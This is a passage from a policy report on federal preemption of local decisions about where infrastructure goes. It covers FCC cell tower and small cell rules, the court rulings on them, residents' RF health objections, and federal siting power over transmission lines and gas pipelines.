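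Local governments challenged this ruling, and in *League of California Cities v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld most of it but held that the FCC had changed the meaning of "concealment elements" without the public notice and comment that a new rule requires. The court also found the new definition inconsistent with the plain text of the 2014 rules, as the FCC recounts in the Federal Register (2025). The FCC proposed the same definition again in September 2025, this time with a comment period. Until it adopts that definition, a town has a better argument that the trees count as concealment elements.

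### The 2018 orders

By 2018 carriers were preparing for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile service, which in cities relies partly on many small antennas placed close together. The FCC wrote special rules for these installations, called small cells, and defined them mainly by size. The structure holding one is usually no more than 50 feet tall, and each antenna is no more than three cubic feet. A small cell is much less conspicuous than a 200-foot tower, but a carrier may want to put hundreds of them on a city's streets.

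In August 2018 the FCC declared that moratoria on telecommunications facilities generally violate section 253. The ruling also covered undeclared moratoria, where a town keeps accepting applications but delays them indefinitely or for so long that companies cannot build. Seven years later the agency was still listing places it said had temporary bans on 5G, including Keene, New Hampshire, and Easton, Connecticut.

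The second order, the FCC's *Accelerating Wireless Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2018), followed in September. It set shorter deadlines for small cells and made it riskier to miss them. Together, the order and the earlier rules created the following system.

| What the company wants to do | Days | If the town misses the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modify an existing tower without a substantial change | 60 | The request is deemed granted once the company gives notice |
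| Put a small cell on an existing structure | 60 | The company can sue, and the FCC presumes an unlawful ban on service |
| Put a small cell on a new structure | 90 | The company can sue, and the FCC presumes an unlawful ban on service |
| Add a larger antenna to an existing structure | 90 | The company can sue over a presumptively unreasonable delay |
| Build a new tower | 150 | The company can sue over a presumptively unreasonable delay |

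The order also limited fees, so cities could no longer rent out space on their poles at whatever price carriers would pay. A town may charge only a reasonable approximation of its reasonable costs, and no more than it charges similar companies. The FCC said it would presume fees lawful up to $500 for an application covering up to five small cells, and up to $270 a year for each small cell in a public street. A town can charge more if it proves that its costs are higher.

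The FCC justified this by arguing that fees in big cities affect service nationwide. Carriers have limited money to invest, and they have to serve the largest cities, which can therefore charge high fees. Those fees leave carriers with less to spend elsewhere. On this theory, a high fee in a big city can amount to a ban on service in a small town, even if the big city gets all the antennas it wants.

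The order also replaced the significant gap test for effective prohibition. The FCC instead asked whether a local requirement "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete, a standard it had first used in a 1997 case about payphones. A carrier could then challenge a refusal even in a neighborhood with good reception, by arguing that it needed the antenna to add capacity or introduce a new service. A town could still object to an antenna's appearance, but only if its requirements were reasonable, objective, published in advance and no stricter than those for other infrastructure.

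Cities from across the country sued, and the Ninth Circuit decided their cases together in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020). The court upheld the moratorium order, the deadlines and the fee limits. One judge dissented on fees because he thought the FCC had not shown that every fee above cost would block service. The court struck down two limits on local appearance rules. The first required cities to treat small cells no more strictly than other infrastructure, but the 1996 law only requires equal treatment among companies offering equivalent services. The second required appearance standards to be objective, which the FCC had not adequately explained.

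### Judges no longer have to follow the FCC

The FCC won much of this with the help of *Chevron*. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court added that earlier decisions under *Chevron* remain precedent. *City of Arlington* and *City of Portland* therefore still stand, but a court elsewhere can interpret the same statutory language differently.

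Some of the FCC's siting rules are more open to legal challenge than others. The Court said in *Loper Bright* that Congress may still leave details to an agency, and gave "reasonable" as an example of a word that can do so. The 1996 law requires towns to act within a "reasonable period of time", so the deadlines are fairly safe. The rules on modifying towers also have firm support, because Congress told the FCC to "implement and enforce" the Spectrum Act. The "materially inhibit" test is more vulnerable because it is the FCC's interpretation of "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting", and a judge may well conclude that a local rule can inhibit a service without prohibiting it.

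A second decision matters more in ordinary siting suits. Under federal law, direct challenges to FCC orders go to the appeals courts, and many trial judges had concluded that they had to follow any order an appeals court had not struck down. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over faxed advertisements, the Supreme Court held that they do not have to. A town sued by a carrier can now argue that the FCC misread the statute, even if it took no part in the earlier challenge.

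T-Mobile, which sued Roswell, Georgia, had once relied on the 2018 order, but by the time the Eleventh Circuit decided the case in May 2026, judges were free to read the statute for themselves. Under that court's reading, a carrier that has been refused a permit gets little help from the FCC's broad test unless it can identify a local rule to challenge.

### What the FCC and Congress tried next

The FCC kept seeking tighter limits on local governments after these defeats. Besides addressing the definition of concealment, its September 2025 proposal raised the possibility of extending the small cell rules to full-size towers. The agency tentatively concluded that it should preempt a long list of local fees, including a base fee of $25,776 in Thurston County, Washington. It asked whether to bar towns from using setbacks, the minimum distances between antennas and homes, to limit exposure to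 RF emissions. It also asked again whether applications should be deemed granted when local governments miss the deadline to decide. The proposal appears to have still been pending in early December 2026.

In June 2026 the FCC turned to wired networks, mainly fiber-optic cable. FCC's *Chairman Carr Proposes to Streamline Permitting Rules for Wireline Infrastructure Builds* (2026) describes a 120-day limit, after which the agency would presume that the local government was unlawfully blocking the project. A town could charge only its direct costs of managing the street for that project, and any free services it demanded from the company would count toward the fee. The FCC accepted replies until November 5 and asked for comment on its authority to adopt the plan (FCC, 2026). In September, Neenan's *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting* (2026) reported that the industry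 and the cities were "still miles apart".

The FCC did finalize a cut to its own environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, and the FCC had long applied it to antennas built under its licenses. *FCC Eases Environmental Policy for Communications Towers* (Stine, 2026) reports that the agency voted to revise those procedures on September 30, 2026. Most wireless facilities will no longer need this review unless they must be registered with the FCC as antenna structures, which mainly affects tall towers and those near airports. Reviews of historic sites and endangered species continue under other laws.

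This change closes a federal route for residents, though it takes no power from towns. Under the old rules, anyone could file a petition claiming that an otherwise exempt antenna might cause significant environmental harm, and the FCC could then require a study. Gayed (2026) reports in an investment newsletter, *The FCC Just Erased Environmental Review for Most New Cell Sites*, that the agency also dropped its requirement for local public notice. The order takes effect on December 17, but some revised procedures must wait for a separate paperwork review.

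The industry's estimate of the benefits is far larger than the FCC's. A draft of the order, the FCC's *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), cites a study filed by CTIA, which found that reviews delay projects by about five months and would cost the economy at least $7.5 billion over ten years. Gayed reports that the FCC itself expects about 13,262 full-size sites a year to escape review, saving $31.5 million, or roughly $2,400 per site. The agency put the total gain for 2026 through 2030 at $169.5 million. The figures are not directly comparable, since the CTIA study covers a longer period and includes historic preservation reviews that the order leaves in place. Still, the gap is large enough to justify caution about industry estimates of what a permit rule costs.

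The American Broadband Deployment Act, H.R. 2289, would have gone much further. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved a version that would write the wireless deadlines into the statute and apply each one to all the permits a project needs. A moratorium would not pause the deadlines. If a town missed its deadline, the permit, even for a new tower, would be deemed granted when the company notified the town. The bill would also make the FCC's regulations on wireless siting "binding on a court", which would undo much of the effect of *McLaughlin* and probably of *Loper Bright* in these cases.

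Local governments objected most to the automatic approvals and the fee limits. The League of Minnesota Cities' *Federal Update* argued that a company could start work before a city had checked the project for safety, and that taxpayers would subsidize private networks because cities could recover only their "actual and direct costs". The industry answered that companies should not have to wait months for routine paperwork. Both complaints are reasonable, since a deadline gives a slow office a reason to hurry but also penalizes a small office that receives a hundred applications at once.

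The committee had approved the bill 26–24, with Republicans in favor and Democrats against, but House leaders pulled it from the schedule in April 2026. The League says the bill lacked the votes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Local Orgs Happy to See Broadband Permitting Bill Stalled* (2026), Republicans had a majority of only five, so a few members worried about their own towns could stop it. Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican who supported the bill, said she regretted that local governments "didn't feel like they were part of the conversation".

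The bill's sponsor, Buddy Carter of Georgia, conceded on December 1 that it would not pass in this Congress (Neenan, 2026, *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill*). The same day, the House passed a different permitting package and sent it to President Trump (Neenan, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Package*). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill* (2026) notes that summaries of that package describe no deadlines for local governments or caps on their fees. The package's broadband provisions only exempt some federally funded cable projects from environmental review. Congress was willing to cut federal paperwork but lacked the votes to take more permit decisions away from towns.

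### Did the rules speed up building?

In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2025) said of the 2018 orders, "Those reforms worked." He claimed that the number of cell sites in service had "more than doubled" since 2018, and that within two years of the reforms, investment in wireless infrastructure had surpassed that of the previous seven years combined.

The industry's own figures contradict the first claim, that the total number of cell sites doubled. CTIA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) counts more than 432,000 cell sites in 2023, nearly 20 percent of them deployed since 2018. If the total had doubled, at least half would have been new. CTIA's annual surveys put the number at about 349,000 at the end of 2018, 396,000 a year later, 417,000 in 2020 and 419,000 in 2021. WIA, another trade group, reports 254,850 full-size sites and 198,100 outdoor small cells at the end of 2025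 in *Wireless Infrastructure by the Numbers*, a total of about 453,000, or roughly 30 percent more than CTIA's 2018 count.

Carr may have been thinking only of small cells. Their number has grown by nearly 120 percent since 2018, according to CTIA's *Americans Used More Wireless Data in 2025*.

Carr's claim about investment is harder to explain. By CTIA's count, carriers spent about $59 billion on their networks in 2019 and 2020 combined, compared with about $200 billion in the seven years before the 2018 orders. He may have meant a narrower kind of spending, but he did not say which.

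Carriers' spending follows the generations of mobile technology. It reached about $33 billion in 2013, while they were building 4G, and fell to about $26 billion in 2017. It then rose to a peak of about $39 billion in 2022 as they built 5G, and fell to nearly $30 billion in 2025. The 2018 rules may have raised spending somewhat in every year, but they cannot explain this pattern because they were in force during both the rise and the fall. Carriers also spent more in 2013, before the rules existed, than in 2025.

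The best evidence that the rules sped building comes from 2019, the first full year of the small cell order. Carriers added about 46,000 sites that year, up from about 26,000 the year before. But they were also launching their first 5G networks, and many states had recently passed small cell laws of their own. Net growth then fell to about 22,000 in 2020 and fewer than 2,000 in 2021. These later figures understate new construction, because T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020 and began shutting down duplicate sites, but they still don't look like a lasting acceleration.

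The fee limits and the shortest deadlines applied only to small cells, so comparing small cells with full-size towers should help show whether the rules sped up building. If about 40 percent of today's sites are small cells, as CTIA reports, their number has risen by roughly 100,000 since 2018. The total for all sites has grown by about as much, so the number of full-size sites has hardly changed. Supporters of the rules would expect this pattern, but carriers also wanted small cells because of how 5G works and would have built many of them under the old rules. In the 2018 order, the FCC cited a forecast that small cells would make up more than 80 percent of new deployments.

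The FCC also had weak evidence for the savings it predicted. It said the 2018 order would eliminate about $2 billion in unnecessary costs and lead to $2.4 billion in additional construction, 97 percent of it in rural and suburban areas. Both numbers came from a study submitted by Corning, which sells more fiber-optic cable when carriers build. Some of the "unnecessary costs" were income for cities, so the savings were partly a transfer from city budgets to carriers. Even if the construction estimate was right, the increase would be less than 1 percent of the $275 billion that the FCC expected carriers to invest over the following decade.

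The rural prediction is also doubtful because lower fees in large cities do not add customers in rural counties. A carrier will build in a rural county only if it expects enough customers there to cover the cost. The savings could help if the carrier had profitable rural projects that it could not otherwise finance, but large carriers can usually borrow for such projects.

A comparison between states would be a better test, but Carr offered none. WIA's *28 States Passed Small Cell Legislation for 5G Deployment* (2019) lists the states that had passed laws to speed up small cells by July 2019. The FCC said its order left nearly all the provisions in those laws alone, so the order should have changed less in those states than in the other 22. If it worked, construction should have sped up more in the other 22 after 2018. The comparison would need care because those 22 include California and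 New York, where carriers had strong reasons to build 5G early whatever the rules.

Counts of antennas also don't show how long permits take, which the deadlines were meant to change. Measuring that would require filing and decision dates from a large sample of towns before and after each rule, much like the backlog data CTIA reported in 2008. On the day Carr declared the reforms a success, the FCC was still asking the public whether its shot clocks had made permitting more efficient and reduced litigation. Carr also complained that some local governments "sit on applications for too long". He may be right that the rules helped where towns followed them and that other towns ignored them, but he gave no figures for either group.

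## What happened to the objections that the telecom rules shut out?

After Congress stopped towns in 1996 from acting on residents' fear of radiofrequency emissions, residents restated it as an objection about views or house prices, or took it to health boards, state courts, the FCC and eventually the federal health department. They have won very little in court. Those who hold this fear strongly appear to be a persistent minority, and many of them would probably have objected under purely local rules too. But they have one well-founded complaint about the FCC, which a federal court ordered in 2021 to explain why its limits protect people from harms other than cancer. Campaigners were still asking for that explanation in 2026.

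### What residents learned to say instead

Under the 1996 law, board members may not refuse a tower because they think it is dangerous if its emissions meet the FCC's limits, and residents who bring up radiation can hurt their own side. In 1999 the Second Circuit upheld an order requiring Oyster Bay, New York, to allow antennas on water tanks. Residents at the hearings had spoken mostly about health and only vaguely about appearance. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit ruled against Loudoun County, Virginia, because its board had listed radio-frequency emissions among several reasons for refusing one facility.

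Residents therefore have a strong incentive to raise other objections, and judges sometimes check whether the excluded objection underlies the new one. In a 2003 case from Carlsbad, California, a federal judge held that a feared drop in house prices does not count if it rests on buyers' fear of radiation. This rule must be hard to explain at a public hearing, because the seller would lose the same amount of money whatever the buyers feared.

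Some campaign material combines the permitted and forbidden arguments. Wired Broadband, Inc.'s *Possible text to include in your Reply Comments*, a template for people writing to the FCC, begins with local knowledge of "scenic views" and historic properties. It then defends setbacks as protection against fire, collapse and falling ice before turning to radiation. Still, a person can dislike the look of a 150-foot pole and also fear its emissions, and readers of a hearing transcript can't tell which came first. Nobody has a good estimate of how many objections about appearance are really about health.

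Mill Valley, a small city north of San Francisco, shows how a council can respond without mentioning emissions. In September 2018 it adopted an urgency ordinance that kept small cells out of residential areas and required 1,500 feet between them elsewhere. TechCrunch reported that the city had received 145 letters against the technology and five in favor, and attributed the ordinance to fears of cancer. But the council regulated location and spacing, which cities may do within limits. Three weeks later, the FCC adopted its small cell order, which gave carriers new grounds to challenge such spacing rules.

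Residents who lose can find the experience bewildering. The *Petition to the FCC*, posted on Change.org to oppose the agency's latest proposal, includes an account by someone who joined neighbors in asking for a tower to be moved and soon found that "the laws seemed to favor the telecommunications companies, rather than our voices."

### What the research has found

Current evidence does not show that a tower operating within the FCC's limits makes its neighbors ill. Unlike X-rays, RF energy is too weak to break chemical bonds in DNA. At high power it heats tissue, and the FCC designed its limits to prevent harmful heating. The scientific dispute is about whether weaker exposure causes harm.

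The World Health Organization recently commissioned 12 systematic reviews of that question. Pappas reports in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* that exposure below existing limits had little or no effect on the risk of cancers such as glioma, a brain tumor, and that there was little or no evidence that it causes symptoms. A 2024 study of more than 250,000 people found no link between phone use and brain cancer. In Australia, brain cancer has not become more common over two decades of enormous growth in wireless use. Most of this research concerns phones, but phones are most people's largest source of exposure, so it should also reassure people who live near towers.

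Some scientists disagree. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies RF radiation as "possibly carcinogenic", and ICBE-EMF, a group of dissenting scientists, promotes a 2026 paper in which Melnick and Moskowitz argue that exposure limits don't account for cancer and reproductive harm seen in animals. Their best evidence comes from a review of animal cancer studies for the World Health Organization, in which Mevissen and colleagues (2025) had high confidence that exposure increased two kinds of tumor in male rats. The best-known of those studies exposed the animals' whole bodies, for longer and at higher levels than people experience under the FCC's rules. These findings are a good reason for more research, but weak evidence that a particular tower is dangerous.

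People who blame towers for headaches or nausea may still have real symptoms. Rubin and colleagues (2010) reviewed 46 blind experiments on people who believed electromagnetic fields made them ill. They found no robust evidence that the fields caused the symptoms, and some evidence that believing they were exposed was enough to make people feel ill.

### The Pittsfield health order

Verizon began operating a tower at 877 South Street in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, in August 2020. People nearby soon complained of headaches, tinnitus and nausea. WAMC's *Pittsfield board of health issues conditional cease and desist order to Verizon* (2022) reports that they came to city meetings for almost two years, and that one of them, Courtney Gilardi, said the tower's radiation had forced her family to leave the area.

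The city's health board tried an argument that a zoning board could not. ProPublica reports that the health board's lawyers saw a "long-shot legal opening" because the FCC's exclusive role might cover only the approval of tower sites, and not illness caused by a tower already in use. In April 2022 the board declared the tower a public nuisance and gave Verizon seven days to request a hearing or shut it down. ProPublica describes the order as the first of its kind in the country.

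Verizon sued in federal court on May 10, and the board withdrew the order. The board's members mainly feared the cost of losing, but some also doubted their evidence, noting that they had no medical records. The order had blamed the tower directly, but the board's chair said at one meeting that people were "being harmed somehow" and that she did not know what was going on.

Six residents then sued the board for backing down. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled against them in July in *Gilardi vs. Board of Health of Pittsfield* (2026). It found that federal law preempted the order because the order stood in the way of a uniform national standard, and it did not decide whether the order broke the specific ban on RF-based siting decisions. On the health risks of RF emissions, the judges wrote, "Congress intended local governments to have no say." It made little difference whether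 Verizon could have satisfied the board without hurting its service.

The same opinion shows that residents have few other options. They had not sued Verizon for compensation, but the court cited a long list of decisions finding that federal law preempts similar injury claims. It also cited a 2020 decision against Berkeley, California, which had tried to require a warning about RF emissions. The court said that residents who think the federal limits are too weak should challenge them in federal court. Campaigners had already done that and won, but their win did not change the limits.

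### The explanation the FCC still owes

In 2013 the FCC opened an inquiry into whether its 1996 limits were still adequate, and in 2019 it closed the inquiry without changing them. The Environmental Health Trust, a group that campaigns on wireless radiation, and Children's Health Defense both sued. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then the chairman of Children's Health Defense, was one of the lawyers on the challengers' brief.

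The D.C. Circuit ruled partly for the challengers in *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021). The FCC had relied on statements from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the evidence showed no harm. The judges found that the FDA's statements did not explain why it had rejected contrary studies, so the FCC could not substitute them for its own reasons. The court ordered the FCC to explain why its limits protect people from harms unrelated to cancer, and to address children, long-term exposure and effects on wildlife. It accepted the FCC's reasoning on cancer and took "no position" in the scientific debate. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the order, arguing that the majority had relied on five tentative articles from a record of more than 10,500 pages. One of those articles listed 31 human studies that found no significant effect on behavior and 20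 that found an effect, which in some cases was an improvement.

Both sides have used the ruling selectively. A campaign factsheet in the Oregon legislature's records, *Environmental Health Trust et al. v. FCC*, quotes the court as saying the factual premise of the limits "may no longer be accurate," but the judges were describing what the challengers' studies implied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Divided D.C. Circuit Remands FCC Retention of 1996 RF Limits* (2021) correctly notes that the court did not find wireless devices unsafe. The law firm also calls such health claims "a significant obstacle" to new wireless networks, which suggests that the 1996 ban never ended them.

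The ruling left the limits in force while the FCC prepared its explanation. *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks* (Dreid, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Environmental Health Trust was still asking the agency to comply. The delay is a serious procedural failure even if the limits are safe. Congress took the health question away from towns and gave it to a federal agency, so residents can reasonably expect that agency to answer it. A good explanation would not persuade everyone, but local officials could show it to people who ask why their concern doesn't count.

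### The objection reaches the health department

Kennedy now runs the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA. KFF Health News' *HHS Studying Cellphone Effects On Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA removed webpages with what an HHS spokesman called "old conclusions" about cellphone radiation, and that HHS said it was studying the subject. In April, the National Institutes of Health's *Characterizing Interactions between Biology and Electromagnetic Radiation* (2026) invited research on how low-intensity electromagnetic radiation affects the body, including possible harms.

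On September 17, HHS (2026) then asked the public and experts for evidence. Pappas reports that it also asked for stories from people who believe that phones, Wi-Fi or other devices have harmed them. Kennedy announced the effort at a Children's Health Defense conference. Kenneth Foster, an emeritus professor of bioengineering, told Pappas that a health agency would normally review all the evidence systematically, and that personal accounts would almost certainly reveal little about hidden harms.

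These developments make the federal position harder to defend at a local hearing, though they don't change the FCC's limits or give towns any power back. For decades, officials have told residents that federal experts had dealt with the health question, and now the federal health department is inviting those residents to reopen it. The FCC also cannot easily answer the 2021 ruling by citing the FDA again while the FDA is withdrawing its earlier statements.

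### Thousands of comments, many of them copied

The FCC's proposal to tighten its siting rules again, *Build America* (2025), gave campaigners a national target. More than 200 individual objections arrived within a few days in mid-November 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC's Wireless Siting Proposal Sparks Wave of Local Opposition* (2025). Theodora Scarato, also a challenger in the 2021 case, counted more than 5,000 comments by mid-January. In *Over 5,000 voices strong* (2026), she describes them as representing over 200 million Americans, presumably counting everyone who lives in a place or belongs to a group that filed.

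Many of the comments came from templates. A comment quoted in CCMI's *Industry Gives Thumbs Down to FCC Proposal to Jumpstart Wireless Infrastructure* (2026) closely follows Wired Broadband, Inc.'s *Example comment*. The quoted comment warns that the rules would force automatic approval of towers after 150 days, although the FCC had only asked whether to adopt such a remedy. It gives more space to property values, historic preservation and public hearings than to radiation. Wireless Estimator's *FCC's ‘Build America’ proposal draws widespread opposition as comments top 3,000* reviewed more than 200 filings and found that most opposed the plan and that health and property values were frequent themes.

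These numbers measure how well campaigners organize more than what the public thinks, although someone who copies a template may still believe what it says. Five thousand comments is a lot for a technical proceeding about permits, but the FCC received about 22 million on net neutrality in 2017, most of them fake.

The 1996 law bars state and local governments from considering health objections, and it told the FCC to set rules on RF emissions. Broadband Breakfast's *Dozens of Orgs Say No to FCC’s Fast-Tracking Wireless Infrastructure* mistakenly reports that the law bars the FCC from considering those objections. A resident who has already heard from the town that only the federal government can consider the health question could easily conclude from such a report that nobody can.

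### Mayors and governors had a different complaint

Local officials mostly objected to losing control of their streets and the income from them. In January 2018, San José Mayor Sam Liccardo resigned from an FCC advisory committee on broadband, complaining that industry members dominated it. When the FCC adopted its small cell order that September, the U.S. Conference of Mayors called it an unprecedented intrusion into local property rights and promised to fight it in court.

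Carriers also asked state legislatures for small cell laws with the same tools as the federal rules: deadlines, limits on fees and a short list of grounds for refusal. About twenty states had passed such laws by September 2018. Some went further than the FCC by treating an application as approved if the city missed the deadline. The FCC cited state fee caps when it set its own. Florida, for example, capped the annual charge for using a city pole at $150. Ohio put its first small cell rules into a December 2016 bill that also regulated pet stores. Dozens of cities sued, and courts struck the rules down because the bill covered unrelated subjects. The state negotiated with the cities and passed a new law in 2018.

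California's legislature passed a small cell bill, SB 649, in 2017 over the objections of nearly 300 cities. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it, writing that he saw "real value" in quicker permits but that cities' interest in managing their streets "requires a more balanced solution than the one achieved in this bill." His veto message did not mention health. In 2021 California did limit local power, through a different law that treats many wireless applications as approved if local governments don't decide on them in time.

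Cities are still protesting. The City of Palo Alto's *Coalition Comments on FCC Proposed Rules Regarding Cell Towers* (2026) describes a joint filing by twenty municipalities, three counties, a special district and four associations with nearly 2,000 members. POTs and PANs' *Cell Tower Regulation Changes?* (2026) lists other requests to the FCC in the same proceeding, including one not to preempt state and local AI regulations prematurely. Slashdot's *Cities Across US Oppose Trump FCC Plan to Preempt Local Broadband Rules* (2026) reports that cities and counties also objected in September 2026 to the FCC's plan for wired networks. These officials have money and authority at stake, so their opposition is not a neutral measure of public feeling. But voters elected many of them, and they helped persuade enough members of Congress to stall H.R. 2289.

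### Did the override cause the backlash?

The fear of RF emissions is older than the federal ban, though the ban may have made some people angrier or more suspicious. In 1993 a Florida man claimed on national television that a cell phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumor, and some zoning boards were already setting their own emission limits when Congress wrote the ban.

In the spring of 2020, arsonists attacked dozens of phone masts in Britain, including one serving an emergency hospital in Birmingham, after rumors linked 5G to the coronavirus. Britain has no federal system and no equivalent of the FCC's 2018 orders, so violent opposition to 5G does not require an American-style override. The comparison is imperfect because England also limits local choice. National policy directs planning authorities not to set health safeguards stricter than international guidelines, and operators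 can put up many masts without full planning permission. The timing of the attacks is more informative than the planning system, because they followed a rumor about the pandemic rather than a change in planning rules.

Polls suggest that strong distrust is a minority view. In *Medical Conspiracy Theories and Health Behaviors in the United States*, Oliver and Wood (2014) found that 20 percent of Americans agreed that health officials knew cell phones caused cancer but were doing nothing because large corporations would not let them. That survey was conducted in 2013, well before 5G and the small cell order. In a May 2020 survey by King's College London and Ipsos MORI, 8 percent of people in the UK believed that Covid symptoms appeared to be linked to 5G radiation. The questions differ too much to show a trend. Neither survey covered who should decide where antennas go, and people who trust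 the science could still think that Congress should leave that decision to the town.

Phone use is also weak evidence of consent. About 98 percent of American adults own a cellphone, according to the Pew Research Center, so fear of radiation has not put many people off the technology. But people can want phone service without accepting an antenna outside their bedroom window or the FCC's authority to allow it there.

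The override probably affected where people directed their opposition. Pittsfield's residents turned to the health board because federal law had closed off the zoning board, and thousands of people wrote to the FCC because it was proposing to limit towns further. The federal rules moved many of these disputes out of town halls, where some residents would have won, and into national politics, where a small group of committed campaigners could work together for years.

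There is little sign of a wider loss of legitimacy. The RF ban has lasted thirty years, and opposition to it has not become a major issue in national elections. But a minority still distrusts the limits despite every court defeat, and one of the lawyers who challenged the FCC now oversees the country's health agencies.

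## What happened when Washington overrode states and localities on energy and nuclear waste?

Federal override has helped build most of the country's long-distance gas pipelines and several gas export terminals on the Gulf Coast. In 2005, Congress created a federal siting power for electric transmission lines, but no line has been built under it. The country also still has no permanent disposal site for spent reactor fuel. Weak legal authority explains much of the failure on power lines. But several pipeline and waste projects failed even after winning in court, usually because they still needed a permit from a state that opposed them or support from federal officials who had turned against them.

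### Power lines: a backstop that FERC never used

States have traditionally decided where high-voltage lines go. A line that crosses three states needs approval from all of them, and the state in the middle may get the towers without much of the electricity. The federal backstop of 2005 let the Energy Department designate "national interest" corridors where a shortage of lines was hurting customers. Within a corridor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could permit a line if the state process failed in certain ways. According to the law firm Stoel Rives in *Ninth Circuit Decision Further Dismantles an Already Weakened Federal Transmission Siting Authority* (2011), a company with a FERC permit could then take land by eminent domain, the power to force owners to sell.

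The statute listed five kinds of failure. A state might lack the authority to approve the line, to consider benefits to other states, or to accept an applicant that had no retail customers there. It might also have attached conditions that stopped the project, or "withheld approval for more than 1 year".

FERC decided that an outright refusal counted as withholding approval. Utility regulators in New York and Minnesota sued, along with two community groups, and the Fourth Circuit ruled for them in *Piedmont Environmental Council v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2009). The judges reasoned that a refusal ends an application, so no one is withholding approval afterwards. They added that FERC's reading would make it "futile" for a state to refuse any transmission line in a corridor, whatever the cost or the environmental damage. They based their ruling on the statute's wording alone,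 without applying the presumption against preemption.

This created an odd incentive, because a state could lose its authority by stalling but keep it by saying no within a year. FERC had argued that Congress would hardly have allowed federal override of crippling conditions but not of refusals. The judges replied that a state that refuses is at least open about it. The electric utilities' trade group appealed to the Supreme Court, but FERC itself opposed the appeal in its *Brief for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in Opposition* (2010), and the Court declined to hear it.

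The corridors did not last either. The Energy Department's two proposals surprised many states, according to Legal Planet's *Putting Cooperation Into Cooperative Federalism*. One covered a broad area from Maryland to New York, and the other covered all of southern California and part of Arizona. In *California Wilderness Coalition v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2011), the Ninth Circuit threw out both, which left FERC with nowhere to use its power. The court ruled that the department had failed to consult the affected states, as Congress required, and had skipped an environmental review.

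Southern California Edison came closest to testing the backstop. After Arizona regulators refused its proposed line to California in 2007, the company began preparing an application to FERC, but it dropped the Arizona part of the project in 2009. Arizona later approved another developer's line along a similar route, and that line began operating in 2024. Three states approved the Trans-Allegheny line from Pennsylvania to Virginia in 2008, while FERC still claimed that it could overrule a refusal. That threat may have helped the line win approval, though nobody has shown that any of the three states would otherwise have refused.

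A separate 2005 provision let the Energy Department join private companies in building transmission lines. In 2016 the department used it to back Plains & Eastern, a 700-mile line for Oklahoma wind power, over the objections of Arkansas's members of Congress. A federal judge upheld the decision the next year. But even with federal backing, the developer had not found enough buyers for the electricity and was already selling part of the project, and the partnership ended in 2018.

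In 2021, Congress fixed the main weakness in the backstop by letting FERC act after a state refusal (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FERC Expands Transmission Siting Authority in National Interest Corridors*, 2024). FERC's implementing rules, Order 1977, were fairly deferential to states. Tiernan and Boshart (2024) report that the agency dropped a plan to process applications while the state was still considering them. FERC's *Order 1977-A* explains that the rules also required developers to prepare plans for engaging with affected communities and included a "Landowner Bill of Rights".

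The repaired power still depended on the Energy Department to designate corridors. In December 2024 the Biden administration chose three for further review, and in August 2026 the Trump administration dropped all of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* (2026) cited public feedback and "the concerns of local communities", but also attacked the corridors as part of a climate agenda, so local opposition may have mattered less than the change of president.

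Four months later, Congress gave Washington more power over these lines. The permitting package the House passed on December 1 became law on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The version senators released in September would have abolished the corridors and let FERC permit any line it found to be in the public interest, as DiGangi reported in *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting* (2026). In *The Senate permitting bill holds promise but needs amendments* (2026), former FERC chairman Mark Christie objected to provisions he considered overreaching. Senators amended the bill in November to address concerns about FERC's authority and consultation with tribes, according to DiGangi's *Permitting bill advances in Senate* (2026).

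EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) reports that the final law still expands federal authority over interstate transmission lines. The Senate passed it 62–33 and the House 249–176, with 46 House Democrats in favor (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026). The cell tower bill that stalled in the same Congress never had comparable support. One reason is that many people who usually defend environmental reviews want more lines for wind and solar power. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) found that even environmental groups fighting the package called its grid reforms vital. No developer has yet tried to use the new authority in a state that opposes a line.

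### Gas pipelines: one federal certificate, and sometimes a state veto

An interstate gas pipeline needs a FERC certificate stating that the project serves "the public convenience and necessity", but it does not need a siting permit from each state. Congress set up the certificate system in 1938 and added eminent domain in 1947, after some states had refused to let pipelines take land unless they delivered gas locally. If a landowner will not sell, the pipeline company can sue in federal court to take the land, and judges often let it start work before they settle the price.

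FERC rarely turns a pipeline down, and the interstate network is now roughly 200,000 miles long. The process can move quickly, as it did for the Rockies Express pipeline, which runs nearly 1,700 miles across eight states from Colorado to Ohio. FERC approved the western half in April 2007 and the eastern half in 2008, and the company finished construction in November 2009. In those same years, the backstop for power lines produced only lawsuits. Federal override does not account for all of the gas network, since many states welcomed pipelines and companies laid much of it before organized opposition became common. But a developer who could plan a route without bargaining separately with eight state siting boards had a clear advantage.

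This speed harmed some landowners. They could not challenge a certificate in court until they had asked FERC to reconsider it, and FERC often postponed its answer for months while the company cut trees and dug trenches. Some owners won the right to a hearing only after the pipeline was in the ground. In 2020, the D.C. Circuit ended FERC's practice of postponing its answers.

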